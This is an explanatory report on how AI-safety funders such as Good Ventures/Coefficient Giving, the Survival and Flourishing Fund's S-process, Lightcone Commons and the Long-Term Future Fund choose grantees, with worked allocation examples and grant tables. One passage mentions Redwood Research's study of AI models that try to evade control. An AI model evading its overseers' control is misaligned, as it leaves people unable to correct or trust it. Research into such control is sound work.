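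Moskovitz joined the discussion and wrote that money was the resource he had most of. He was short of energy, attention and political influence, and each controversial grant used some of them up because he had to defend it. He thought this was worth doing for causes he firmly believed in. For example, he was already anxious about retribution for his national political work but had chosen to bear it. He wasn't prepared to do the same for insect welfare because he was not yet convinced of the case for it. He worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on their makers. He hoped other donors would fund such work. He objected to calling these concerns "PR risk" because he found the term too narrow.

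He also wrote that he had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust the rationality community by default, and that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. Habryka complained that the new policy excluded whole circles of people regardless of a project's merits. Moskovitz answered that the exclusions had to be broad in practice.

The withdrawal had little to do with how dangerous anyone thought AI was. It covered causes unrelated to AI, such as shrimp welfare, and Moskovitz wanted to give more of his limited attention to AI safety. But the cuts were broad enough to affect some of the most alarmed people in the field, who had gathered for years in the community he was leaving.

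On 1 October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures had partly changed its position and was now open to work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some smaller subjects, such as research on humanity's long-run prospects. It would consider proposals in the last two groups case by case. He didn't think this was a huge change, given how much the staff now worked with other donors. Even so, a grantee still relying on the 2024 list, by then about sixteen months old, would have been wrong about several of its entries.

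### What Moskovitz and Tuna believe about AI

Nine days later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, Moskovitz called himself "pretty much a short timelines person" on AI and said he expected something pretty bad to happen. In the longer run, he thought several powerful AI systems would probably coexist, "if we survive". He had once dismissed the subject as science fiction, and later assumed that developers would keep dangerous systems off the internet and switch them off if anything went wrong. After watching companies connect their models to the internet almost at once, he now thinks those assumptions were silly.

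Moskovitz thinks the problem is urgent and is apparently quite worried about the risk itself, though he gave no number. The remedies he favors are more moderate. He thinks development should be slower and supports some regulation, but he said that the people who want a pause are a particular subgroup and that he had not signed their letter. He mentioned the "very confident statements" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone, and described Open Philanthropy's own rhetoric as "more measured". Moskovitz is also a board observer at Anthropic and was an early donor to OpenAI. He said he hadn't resolved the tension between funding safety and supporting companies whose work may create danger.

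Tuna came to her concern differently. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (2026), she said that her heart had long been in global health. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety, but she did not share their urgency. Her mind changed as she watched AI improve year after year and trusted the colleagues who knew most about it, not because of any single argument.

The couple seem to use their advisers somewhat differently. Tuna says the lesson she has taken most to heart is to let the people who understand an issue best set the direction, even where it feels less intuitive to her. Moskovitz told Stratechery that he sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but hadn't had time to argue his side. He gave up running Asana, his software company, partly to have more time for philanthropy. The extent to which Good Ventures grants reflect his level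 of alarm rather than the staff's may therefore be changing.

### The critics and the MIRI grants

Habryka made the strongest public case against the funder in 2024, soon after the withdrawal. He wrote that Open Philanthropy might no longer want to fund any organisation he had historically been excited about. Those he listed as unable to get its money included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded; the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford; and his own Lightcone. In his view, people who wanted this money had to avoid saying anything weird or controversial, and avoid associations that might embarrass Moskovitz. Nobody would tell them this, and they would just receive less and less money until they worked it out. He said he was speculating about motives but felt confident about the broad trend.

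He had a stake, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. The Future of Humanity Institute was a weak example because Oxford had closed it that April. He also guessed wrongly, though with much uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get a grant. Redwood studies how to use AI models safely even when the models are trying to evade control. It received $36 million in November 2025, as Smith reports, and Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years.

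MIRI is the better test, because its people were among the most pessimistic in the field and the funder has a long record with it. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations. The staff weren't convinced that MIRI's mathematical approach to safety was worth more than the alternatives, and found its technical quality hard to judge. They also feared that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than they intended, because they had made few others in the field.

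A year later they recommended $3.75 million over three years, to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Two things had changed, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. An outstanding machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The staff had also made several other AI grants, so one to MIRI would stand out less. They were still sceptical because of most of their technical advisers' opinions, but they supported the grant because MIRI's research was so different from everyone else's and had, in their judgement, a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

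| Open Philanthropy's recommendations for MIRI | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2016, general support | $500,000 |
| 2017, general support over three years | $3,750,000 |
| 2019, general support over two years | $2,652,500 |
| 2020, general support | $7,703,750 |
| Programme to retrain people for AI safety | $150,000 |

The total is about $14.8 million. The early reservations were about the quality and usefulness of the research, and the staff counted MIRI's "distinctive perspectives" in its favour. This suggests that pessimism did not put Coefficient Giving off.

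The grants are old, however, and MIRI was mainly a research group when it received them. It has since turned to campaigning publicly for a halt to the development of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's public statements have become bleaker. Habryka accepts that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had funded nearly everyone on his list, directly or indirectly. Between then and 2024, MIRI changed its work, Good Ventures lost patience with the rationality community, and Holden Karnofsky, who had long led Open Philanthropy, stepped away from it. Any of these changes could explain why the money stopped.

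In the same discussion, a second critic, concerned mostly with policy work, reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers, usually because it considered the people involved too inexperienced. The critic thought this had become less severe over time and acknowledged that it might sometimes have prevented harm. The critic named no cases, so outsiders can't check whether those people were too inexperienced or just too blunt.

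Muehlhauser replied to criticism of this kind that he considers the leading AI companies' precautions inadequate, that several grantees regularly criticise those companies in official statements, and that he would like more of them to do so. He later posted a colleague's list of examples. Habryka pointed out that some of the writers on it were journalists at a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser corrected the mistake. The other examples are reasonable evidence that grantees can attack AI companies and keep their funding, but they don't show that a grantee can call for the companies' work to stop.

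### What a refusal may screen for

A donor who turns down a group alarmed about AI could be reacting to the group's risk estimate, its proposed remedy, its public style, or the political and reputational trouble a grant might bring. The evidence is strongest for political and reputational trouble and weakest for the risk estimate.

Good Ventures and its advisers have more or less said that exposure to criticism affects which grants they make. Moskovitz described the burden of defending grants. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had ruled out some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and that a shortage of promising groups was a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. Habryka doubted this and thought that the staff didn't know most of the people who could do such work. Berger said in September 2026 that "being weird is a cost", but also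 that funding unpopular but well-argued causes is a proper job for philanthropy.

A donor that avoids groups that could hurt its reputation can easily seem to be avoiding groups that are alarmed about AI. A conservative think tank that puts the risk at 2% may be unwelcome because of its politics, and a rationalist group that puts it at 90% may be unwelcome because of its associations. An observer who saw only groups of the second kind on a list of rejections might conclude that the donor punishes pessimism. Such associations don't rule out funding permanently, since Moskovitz is now putting money into Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced.

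Public style is harder to separate from the merits of what somebody says. Moskovitz's approval of measured rhetoric and the complaint about policymakers both suggest a preference about style. So does a comment that a member of the AI staff made in a personal capacity while the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy. This person worried that some activists for a pause overstate or simplify their claims, and feared winning quick victories with bad arguments. But Muehlhauser has said that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should argue it loudly and repeatedly, because a lack of political will is the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. His encouragement did not commit anyone to funding them, though.

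The evidence on remedies is mixed. Moskovitz keeps his distance from calls for a pause, and the staff's preference for knowledge and training over advocacy makes them less likely to fund campaigns of any kind. The same staff member thought that calling for a pause might win over the public but put off the experts whom officials trust. Yet this person also credited the Future of Life Institute's pause letter with starting a useful public debate in Europe, and said that the advocacy they personally liked went well beyond what Open Philanthropy should fund.

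Coefficient Giving also pays for research that a moratorium would need. The October 2025 essay lists grants to two think tanks, the Center for New American Security and RAND, which have studied ways to build enforcement into AI chips. Governments that agreed to stop training the largest models would want a way like this to detect violations. A researcher who favours a ban may therefore have a fair chance of a grant to work out how to enforce it, but a poor chance of one to campaign for it publicly. This suggests that Coefficient Giving gives the type of work at least as much weight as the policy the applicant favours.

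There is no evidence in the record that a high risk estimate rules a grantee out. Muehlhauser, who helps choose the grants, wrote in 2025 that his own view since 2010 has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power over the future. When he takes into account the opinions of others who have studied the question, he is less sure, and his estimate hasn't always stayed above 50%. He traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky mainly to how confident anyone can be about a technology that nobody yet understands. Coefficient Giving has also funded people who think there is no catastrophic risk. Staff might still prefer a grantee who puts the risk at 60% to one who puts it at 99%, if they took near-certainty as a sign of poor judgement.

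## The S-process: how evaluators who disagree divide the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't require its evaluators, called recommenders, to agree on grants. At Coefficient Giving, by contrast, an investigator has to persuade at least one colleague before a grant can go ahead. Each SFF recommender works out how to spend a share of the donor's money, and software combines their answers into one list of grants. SFF calls this the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". An applicant whom most of the recommenders dislike can still get a large grant, which matters to anyone whose views about AI are unpopular.

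### From application to grant

An applicant fills in one form, which also serves as a request for a speculation grant, a quick payment from a speculator whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers has chosen. An applicant's account, *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026), describes about 40 speculators, each with a separate budget. Any one of them can approve a request.

A speculation grant guarantees the applicant a place in the full round. A recommender can also let in an applicant that no speculator backed, but this is rare. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. The grant is usually an advance, which SFF subtracts from the amount recommended in the round. If the advance was larger, the applicant keeps the difference. In 2025, speculators gave the Secure AI Project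 $520,000. The recommendation in the round was only $383,000, so the project kept the full $520,000.

The recommenders skim every admitted application and choose some to investigate. For each of these, a recommender draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how valuable another dollar to the applicant would be at each level of funding. The curve normally falls as funding rises, since a small group's first $100,000 may determine whether it exists, while its tenth $100,000 may only pay for a better office. Recommenders don't have to name a grant size, because the software calculates one from the curves.

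The S-process spends each recommender's money in turns. On each turn, it gives a little of that money to the applicant the recommender values most, given everything the applicant has already received from anyone. Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $200,000 each and spend $50,000 a turn. The applicants are Harbour Lab, which tests AI models; the Lantern Campaign, which wants a moratorium; and a training course for new researchers.

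| Value placed on each further $50,000 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: Lantern Campaign | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana: training course | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana: Harbour Lab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: Lantern Campaign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: training course | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben: Harbour Lab | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to Lantern. Ben then gives $50,000 to the course, which lowers Ana's value for the next payment there from 7 to 5, so she spends her second and third turns on Lantern. By her fourth turn, another payment to Lantern is worth 4 to her, so she gives to the course. Ben spends his last three turns on Harbour Lab. Lantern and Harbour Lab end up with $150,000 each and the course with $100,000.

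A committee that funded only what both of them liked would have funded only the course. Under the S-process, Ben's low opinion of Lantern keeps his own money from going there but doesn't reduce what Ana spends on it. Ana can't get more for Lantern by inflating all her numbers. If she multiplied them all by a hundred, the grants would stay the same, because the software compares her numbers only with each other.

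The recommenders see the simulated result and then argue about it. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) announcement of its grants for the second half of that year, they choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. They can change their curves until the end of the last meeting.

The donor's own views also affect the result, because the donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing the value of letting each of them direct the next dollar. Suppose the donor trusts Ana more and gives her $300,000 and Ben $100,000, and she takes three turns before each of his. Her third turn now goes to the course before Ben has spent anything, so he spends both of his turns on Harbour Lab. Lantern's grant rises to $200,000 and Harbour Lab's falls to $100,000, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

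Finally, the donor can adjust the grants or ignore the result. In 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided to give it $1 million.

### What Tallinn asks for

Tallinn's published priorities guide the speculators and give applicants some idea of what he wants. His main concern is that AI could cause human extinction, and he writes on his website that "literally everyone under the age of 60 is personally at risk". *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) divides the AI priorities into restrictive and constructive work. Liron Shapira, a recommender in the 2026 round, wrote the post to encourage applications.

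The restrictive projects would slow AI companies down or make them answerable. They include speed limits on training, veto committees, global off-switches, certification of large data centres, liability laws, and rules that people must be told when they are dealing with a machine. The constructive projects are meant for the possibility that powerful AI may arrive anyway. They include tools for better collective thinking, safety guidelines with limits that people can read and check, and hardware that reports or shuts down automatically under set conditions. Tallinn is also interested in "protective moralities" that might lead an AI nobody can control to treat people well.

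A moratorium group fits fairly well among the restrictive projects, since a global off-switch is close to a halt. Some of these groups have received small amounts through this kind of process. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants, a sister programme with its own recommenders and Tallinn as its largest donor, recommended $20,000 for the protest group PauseAI and $88,900 for a project listed as "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement".

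Tallinn is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to Shapira, having led its first major investment round. He asks for speed limits on training even though they would presumably make his shares less valuable. A stake in an AI company therefore gives a donor a reason to avoid the most alarmed grantees, but it doesn't always determine which grantees the donor funds. The OpenAI Foundation may behave differently, since its stake is in the company it controls.

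His interests also go well beyond AI. In 2026 SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and an estimated $2–4 million.

### One enthusiast in twelve

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations made by twelve recommenders, with Tallinn as the only donor. Six recommenders sat on the Main Track. Three sat on the Freedom Track, which focuses on ways to prevent concentrations of authority, and three on the Fairness Track, which focuses on ways AI could help people with little power. All twelve could evaluate any application that had a speculation grant. SFF also created a thirteenth, artificial recommender by averaging the curves of the other twelve.

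| Grantee, 2025 | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Averaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 | $2,035,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
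| All grantees | $14.97M | $13.99M | $1.8M | $3.58M | $34.33M |

MIRI, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, received the third-largest recommendation in the round, 97% of it from a track with three members. GovAI, a policy research institute, got nothing from the Main Track and most of its money from the averaged recommender.

Averaging favours applicants that many recommenders value moderately over those that one recommender values highly. If one recommender in twelve values an applicant's next dollar at 10 and the others value it at nothing, the average is about 0.8. An applicant that all twelve value at 3 has an average of 3, so the averaged recommender would rank it higher, even though the first applicant's supporter would not. GovAI and FAR AI, a technical safety research group, look like applicants with broad, moderate support, and MIRI looks like one with strong support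 from a few. But the averaged recommender also takes account of what others have already given, and it may have given MIRI nothing because their $1.6 million was as much as the average opinion of MIRI justified.

SFF says it designed the process to favour projects "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that please everybody. In 2025, 30 of the 88 recommendations got all their money from a single track, though each track has several members, so this doesn't prove that one person was responsible. Recommenders could also publicly disown a grant. At least two did so for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but it still received a recommendation of $667,000, most of it from the Main Track.

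A divisive applicant's chances depend heavily on the number of evaluators. Suppose only one evaluator in twenty would support it, and that evaluators form their opinions independently. The chance that at least one of twelve supports it is about 46%, while the chance that a majority does is less than one in a million. Speculation grants work similarly. If 40 speculators all read the application, the chance that at least one approves is about 87%. Real evaluators share friends and reading, so the true chance of finding at least one supporter is probably lower, but the S-process would still give such an applicant a much better chance than a majority vote.

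The recommenders had very unequal amounts of money to direct. The Freedom Track directed about $4.7 million per member, the Main Track $2.5 million and the Fairness Track $0.6 million, so an applicant with one keen supporter on the Freedom Track was much better off than an applicant with one on the Fairness Track. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million in total, but it directed $13.99 million. Presumably, Tallinn either valued the Freedom recommenders' judgement highly or raised the amounts at the end.

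#### Reading the tracks

The Freedom and Main Tracks do not divide recommenders into those who are alarmed about AI and those who are moderate. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, help run MIRI and are among the most alarmed people in the field. The Main Track was also the largest supporter of the AI Futures Project, whose head co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which advanced AI arrives very soon. The Freedom recommenders gave $749,000 to a technology policy centre at RAND, an establishment think tank. SFF wrote that recommenders had crossed the track boundaries so often that the distinction meant less than usual.

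MIRI's $46,000 is poor evidence that the Main Track's recommenders thought little of MIRI, partly because two of the six, Soares and Bourgon, worked there. Many funds would require them to stay out of decisions about their own employer, but SFF's announcement contains no conflict-of-interest rule, so it is unclear whether they abstained. If they did, the $46,000 came from the other four recommenders, without MIRI's two likeliest supporters. The order of spending may also have mattered, because a Main Track recommender who liked MIRI fairly well could have decided that the Freedom Track had already given it enough.

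MIRI could count on only $215,000 of its $1,607,000, which it had as a speculation grant. The other $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would pay a dollar for each dollar MIRI raised elsewhere by the end of 2025. GovAI chose a $696,000 pledge that paid 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it needed almost $2.8 million from other donors to collect all of it. Matching pledges made up about 28% of the money SFF recommended in 2025. The software gave a boost to applicants who accepted them, because it counted the outside money they would have to raise.

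#### Bigger rounds

The 2025 total was well above SFF's estimate of $10–20 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* (2025) also lists totals above the estimates for the first half of 2023 ($21 million against $10 million) and the main round of 2024 ($19.86 million against $5–15 million). Tallinn seems to spend more when he sees more that he likes, so a new alarmed group doesn't have to take all its money from the existing ones.

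SFF expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds, but Moskovitz's contribution brought the main round alone well above that range. If the two donors weighed the recommenders separately, as the donors did in 2023, an evaluator either of them trusted could direct a good deal of money.

The 2026 recommenders included Shapira and the blogger Scott Alexander, who mentioned his role in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. SFF and its donors draw up the list of candidates together, so donors influence the outcome before anyone draws a curve.

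### Thirty hours and two hundred applications

The S-process relies on recommenders' judgments of the applicants, but recommenders have little time to form them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, wrote that he had worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still couldn't seriously investigate every exciting application, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

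Zach, a Main Track recommender in 2026, was much harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but he said the required tasks alone took far longer. Recommenders had to spend an hour skimming 150 to 200 applications and scoring each for interest, which allows about 18 seconds each if there are 200. They also had to evaluate at least 50 applications. Thirty hours would allow at most 36 minutes for each, with no time left for meetings or skimming. Zach thought he had read no application in full, and said recommenders often worked from AI summaries.

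He also doubted that the curves always reflected what recommenders intended. One experienced recommender's curves assigned no value to funding above $1.7 million for any applicant, and the recommender changed them after Zach objected. Another participant, who thought they might be the person in question, said the figure made more sense in context. He suspected that few recommenders understood how the software treated matching pledges, and that several had left the settings at their defaults. Mistakes like these can change how much applicants receive even when nobody's opinion of them has changed, so small differences between grants in the 2025 table may mean very little.

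Ethan, who runs the company that operates SFF, answered in the comments that recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but only had to form opinions on 50. The other required work was the same as the year before, and recommenders could use the software to divide proposals among themselves. A bug that kept them from finishing the skimming affected three proposals, and the company fixed it within a day of the report. He replied to the complaint that applicants wait five months for a decision by noting that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May. He also feared that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would compete with the careful ones for attention.

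Not every applicant shared Zach's dislike of the process. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* praises the option to revise an application after submitting it. When a Main Track recommender called the project's description too abstract, the applicant rewrote it before the deadline. A commenter on Zach's post who was used to US National Institutes of Health applications, which can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form easy by comparison.

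Recommenders' shortage of time probably helps applicants they already know. People in this field tend to know others with similar views, so a recommender who is alarmed about AI is likely to be better informed about groups that are too. Recommenders could then be funding groups they know while appearing to fund groups they agree with about the risk. An unknown group with the same views would do worse, and readers of the grant list couldn't tell why.

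Zach also said that SFF had recently tried out confusing eligibility rules, some of them meant to keep "advocacy" from taking a large share of the funding. Moratorium campaigns are advocacy almost by definition, so such a limit could hurt them even if Tallinn and every recommender sympathised with their aims. Ethan's reply didn't address the rules. Another recommender from the round endorsed Zach's criticisms and said that SFF had asked them not to write about their main concern until it settled its policy in September. They didn't say what the concern was.

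He also thought recommenders paid too little attention to what Good Ventures would fund anyway. He said that Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to leave its fully funded grantees alone and support good projects that, for its own reasons, it won't fund. If SFF's recommenders ignore what Good Ventures will fund, they will sometimes pay for things that would have happened without them. The two donors will then share more grantees than either intends, and less of the flexible money will go to the unusual applicants who depend on it. Still, Zach thought SFF did more good than harm. He estimated that its grants achieved more than half of what a better system could have achieved with the same budget.

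### Lightcone Commons and the shared bill

Zach ended by hoping that SFF's donors would move to a new system that Habryka was about to launch. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, described a platform based on the S-process but without several features that recommenders had complained about. Recommenders, whom it calls evaluators, can ignore applications outside their expertise and don't have to attend meetings. An application doesn't need a speculation grant to be considered, the software gives matching pledges no special treatment, and there are no tracks. The form has four required sections. After the first round, Habryka planned to hold a round every three months.

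The larger change is that many donors can take part. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join, and no donor can block another's grant. Each donor ranks projects, evaluators or both in the order they would fund them, and each evaluator ranks projects. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

Suppose one donor has $20 million and another has $5 million. The larger donor would fund a certain project up to $100,000, and the smaller one up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 four to one, so the larger donor pays $80,000 and the smaller one $20,000. Only the smaller donor wants to go further, so it pays the next $50,000 alone. The project gets $150,000, with $80,000 from the larger donor and $70,000 from the smaller one.

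Without such a rule, each donor would have a reason to wait. If the smaller donor gave first, it would pay the whole $150,000, and the larger one would pay nothing because the project would already have more than it thought worthwhile. If the larger donor gave first, it would pay $100,000 and the smaller one would pay only the remaining $50,000. Under the rule, the smaller donor pays $80,000 less than if it gave first and $20,000 more than if it gave last. The project also avoids a long wait while both donors hold back.

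Habryka's tentative list of first-round donors in July was as follows:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M, and $10M over the first year if the round went well |
| An anonymous donor | at least $3M |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund | about $2M |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
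| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

The others pledged more than $14 million, enough to meet Tallinn's condition. There were fewer separate judgements than the list suggests, because Caleb Parikh managed the ARM Fund, headed the Long-Term Future Fund and was also one of the evaluators.

Habryka expected the round to distribute $15–25 million and aimed to announce its recommendations by 23 October. At the start of November, Manifund estimated the total at about $45 million. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report about the round on its website.

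The evaluators Habryka had confirmed in July were Yudkowsky, Soares, Mowshowitz, Parikh, Habryka himself, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, and the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand. As a group, they were fairly alarmed about the risk. Habryka also hoped to recruit people from other parts of the field, such as Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, but they hadn't agreed to take part.

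### Whether shared rounds weaken sorting

Donors in a shared round can save money without resolving their disagreements. Suppose the $20 million donor is moderate, the $5 million donor is alarmed, and they both like a training course. If the alarmed donor would otherwise have paid for the whole course, splitting the bill saves it $80,000. It then gives that money to the next project on its list, which might be a moratorium campaign that the moderate donor would never fund, so the campaign gets more money but still has only one donor.

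In this case, sharing a round makes sorting easier without reducing it. It can also make the funding record misleading. Outside the platform, the moderate donor might have left the course for the alarmed donor to fund, and only the alarmed donor would have been listed. Under the splitting rule, both donors are listed whenever both have some interest in a project. Co-funding in a shared round is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than co-funding by donors who acted separately.

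Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are both alarmed about AI and used the same recommenders in the second half of 2023, but they divided their money very differently. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund figures, FLI gave to four organisations and Tallinn to more than 30, including all four of FLI's. FLI gave $365,000 to the Future Society, a policy nonprofit, while Tallinn's share of the recommendation was $11,000. FLI gave the Oxford China Policy Lab $252,000, and Tallinn gave it $1,000.

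Delegation is the more likely way for a shared round to weaken sorting. In the model with a $100 million moderate donor and a $30 million alarmed one, the grantee with a 90% risk estimate got $20 million. If the moderate donor let an evaluator with the alarmed donor's preferences spend $10 million of its budget, that grantee would get about $27 million. The moderate donor would only have to believe that the evaluator was good at finding projects, and could keep its own view of the risk.

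Lightcone Commons makes this easier. Donors can read the applications and most of the evaluations, and watch evaluators debate each other, before they commit money. Moskovitz, who wrote in 2024 that he didn't trust the rationality community by default, is now paying into a platform that members of that community run and partly staff. But he doesn't have to follow its evaluators. Donors can bring their own, choose only those with moderate views, or fund projects directly, so whether his money reaches more alarmed groups depends on how he directs it.

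Donors can also influence who applies. The research organisation Ought sponsors the Epistemics Fund, which has its own entrance to the platform. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* says that applications will also enter the standard round. All the other donors therefore see groups that applied because of one sponsor's interests, which helps applicants who don't know which donors share their views.

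The evaluators' pay could tempt some of them to moderate their recommendations. They receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, or $20,000 for each $1 million, so an evaluator who persuades a rich donor with moderate views will earn more than one who appeals only to a less wealthy donor who is more alarmed about AI. Evaluators with strong convictions may not care, and one known for unusual judgement might attract donors who already have plenty of conventional advice.

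## Open funds, wealthy individuals and small donors

If Coefficient Giving declines an organisation and no S-process recommender is keen on it, the organisation can still apply to a fund that takes applications from anyone, look for a rich individual, or appeal to the public. Different people decide in each case, and some of them want the views that put off other donors.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

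The LTFF's grants averaged about $43,000 and went largely to individuals and new projects. All its managers worked on it part-time. The fund's outgoing head explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that it relied on people who spent most of their working time on the kind of work it funded, such as research or running organisations. Full-time grantmakers, the head argued, have too little contact with that work to understand it deeply, and so find it hard to back promising ideas that are overlooked or "low status".

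An applicant with unusual views therefore depended on the opinions of the few practitioners who managed the fund. At least one of them, Habryka, was likely to consider such applicants seriously, because he had complained publicly that Good Ventures was excluding people like his colleagues.

But the managers couldn't fund grants freely. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund, carried the legal risk, and some of the grants the head was most excited about were the riskiest. They included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy advocacy. Others could have hurt CEA's reputation. These grants took up disproportionate time, and the head gradually began to consider only what CEA could comfortably handle. Moskovitz had complained of something similar when he wrote about having to defend controversial grants. A pooled fund with many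 small donors can evidently become as cautious as a billionaire's foundation, which would make it harder for a moratorium campaign to get a grant even from sympathetic managers.

This friction was one reason the fund closed. The managers also wanted to work on other projects, such as Lightcone Commons, and by 2026 applicants had many more funders to choose from than in 2017. The head didn't want to hand the name to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. For the same reason, the old managers kept the final say over the $2.8 million set aside for existing applicants. Lightcone waived its fees on the part of this money that went through Lightcone Commons, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that a bigger worry than fees was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of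 the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

The Transformative AI Fund, by contrast, has a full-time leader, Lowe Lundin, who used to run AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. EA Funds is hiring a full-time colleague for him. It hopes to repeat the growth of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it attributes mainly to a full-time leader and a strong team. The LTFF's former head, who is advising the new fund, has argued that full-time grantmakers struggle to develop the best judgement. It is too early to tell who is right, because the fund's first quarterly report isn't due until the end of 2026.

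Its stated scope is also narrower than that of the LTFF, which could fund anything that might improve the long-term future, though in its last few years it mostly funded work on AI risk. The new fund covers technical safety, governance, forecasting and the training of newcomers, and will consider biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. A small minority of grants may go to subjects such as whether digital minds can suffer. The fund accepts applications at any time. Grants will typically be below $150,000 and seldom above $300,000, so it could help someone start a moratorium group but couldn't sustain a large one.

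The closure also left small donors with fewer grantmakers to rely on. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, runs a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. Since 2023 it had split that fund between the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and both are closing. It approached eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Only one was ready, and it works on nuclear weapons. Until the next evaluations in early 2027, Giving What We Can will have no vetted fund for AI risk, so donors who want one will have to wait, trust an unvetted fund or choose grantees themselves.

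### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, gives some of its money to regrantors, individuals who can each spend a budget without a committee's approval. Applicants post proposals on the site, where anyone can read and comment on them, and a regrantor who likes one can fund it within days.

One enthusiastic regrantor is enough to get a project funded, just as one enthusiastic evaluator is in the S-process, but a regrantor doesn't have to wait for a funding round or take other evaluators' spending into account. Only that regrantor's view of the risk matters, so an applicant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent has to convince only one person who finds that estimate reasonable.

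The publicity has a drawback for such applicants, though. They can stress different things in private applications to Coefficient Giving and to Tallinn. Both donors' staff can read a Manifund proposal, so moderate donors may also see what an applicant wrote to please an alarmed regrantor.

Manifund's totals overstate how much money its regrantors allocate, because AISTOF supplied about 40% of the 2026 total up to November and chose those grants itself.

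### The Future of Life Institute and Vitalik Buterin

FLI has asked for more drastic measures than almost any other donor. In March 2023 it published an open letter urging a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, which would ban its development until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

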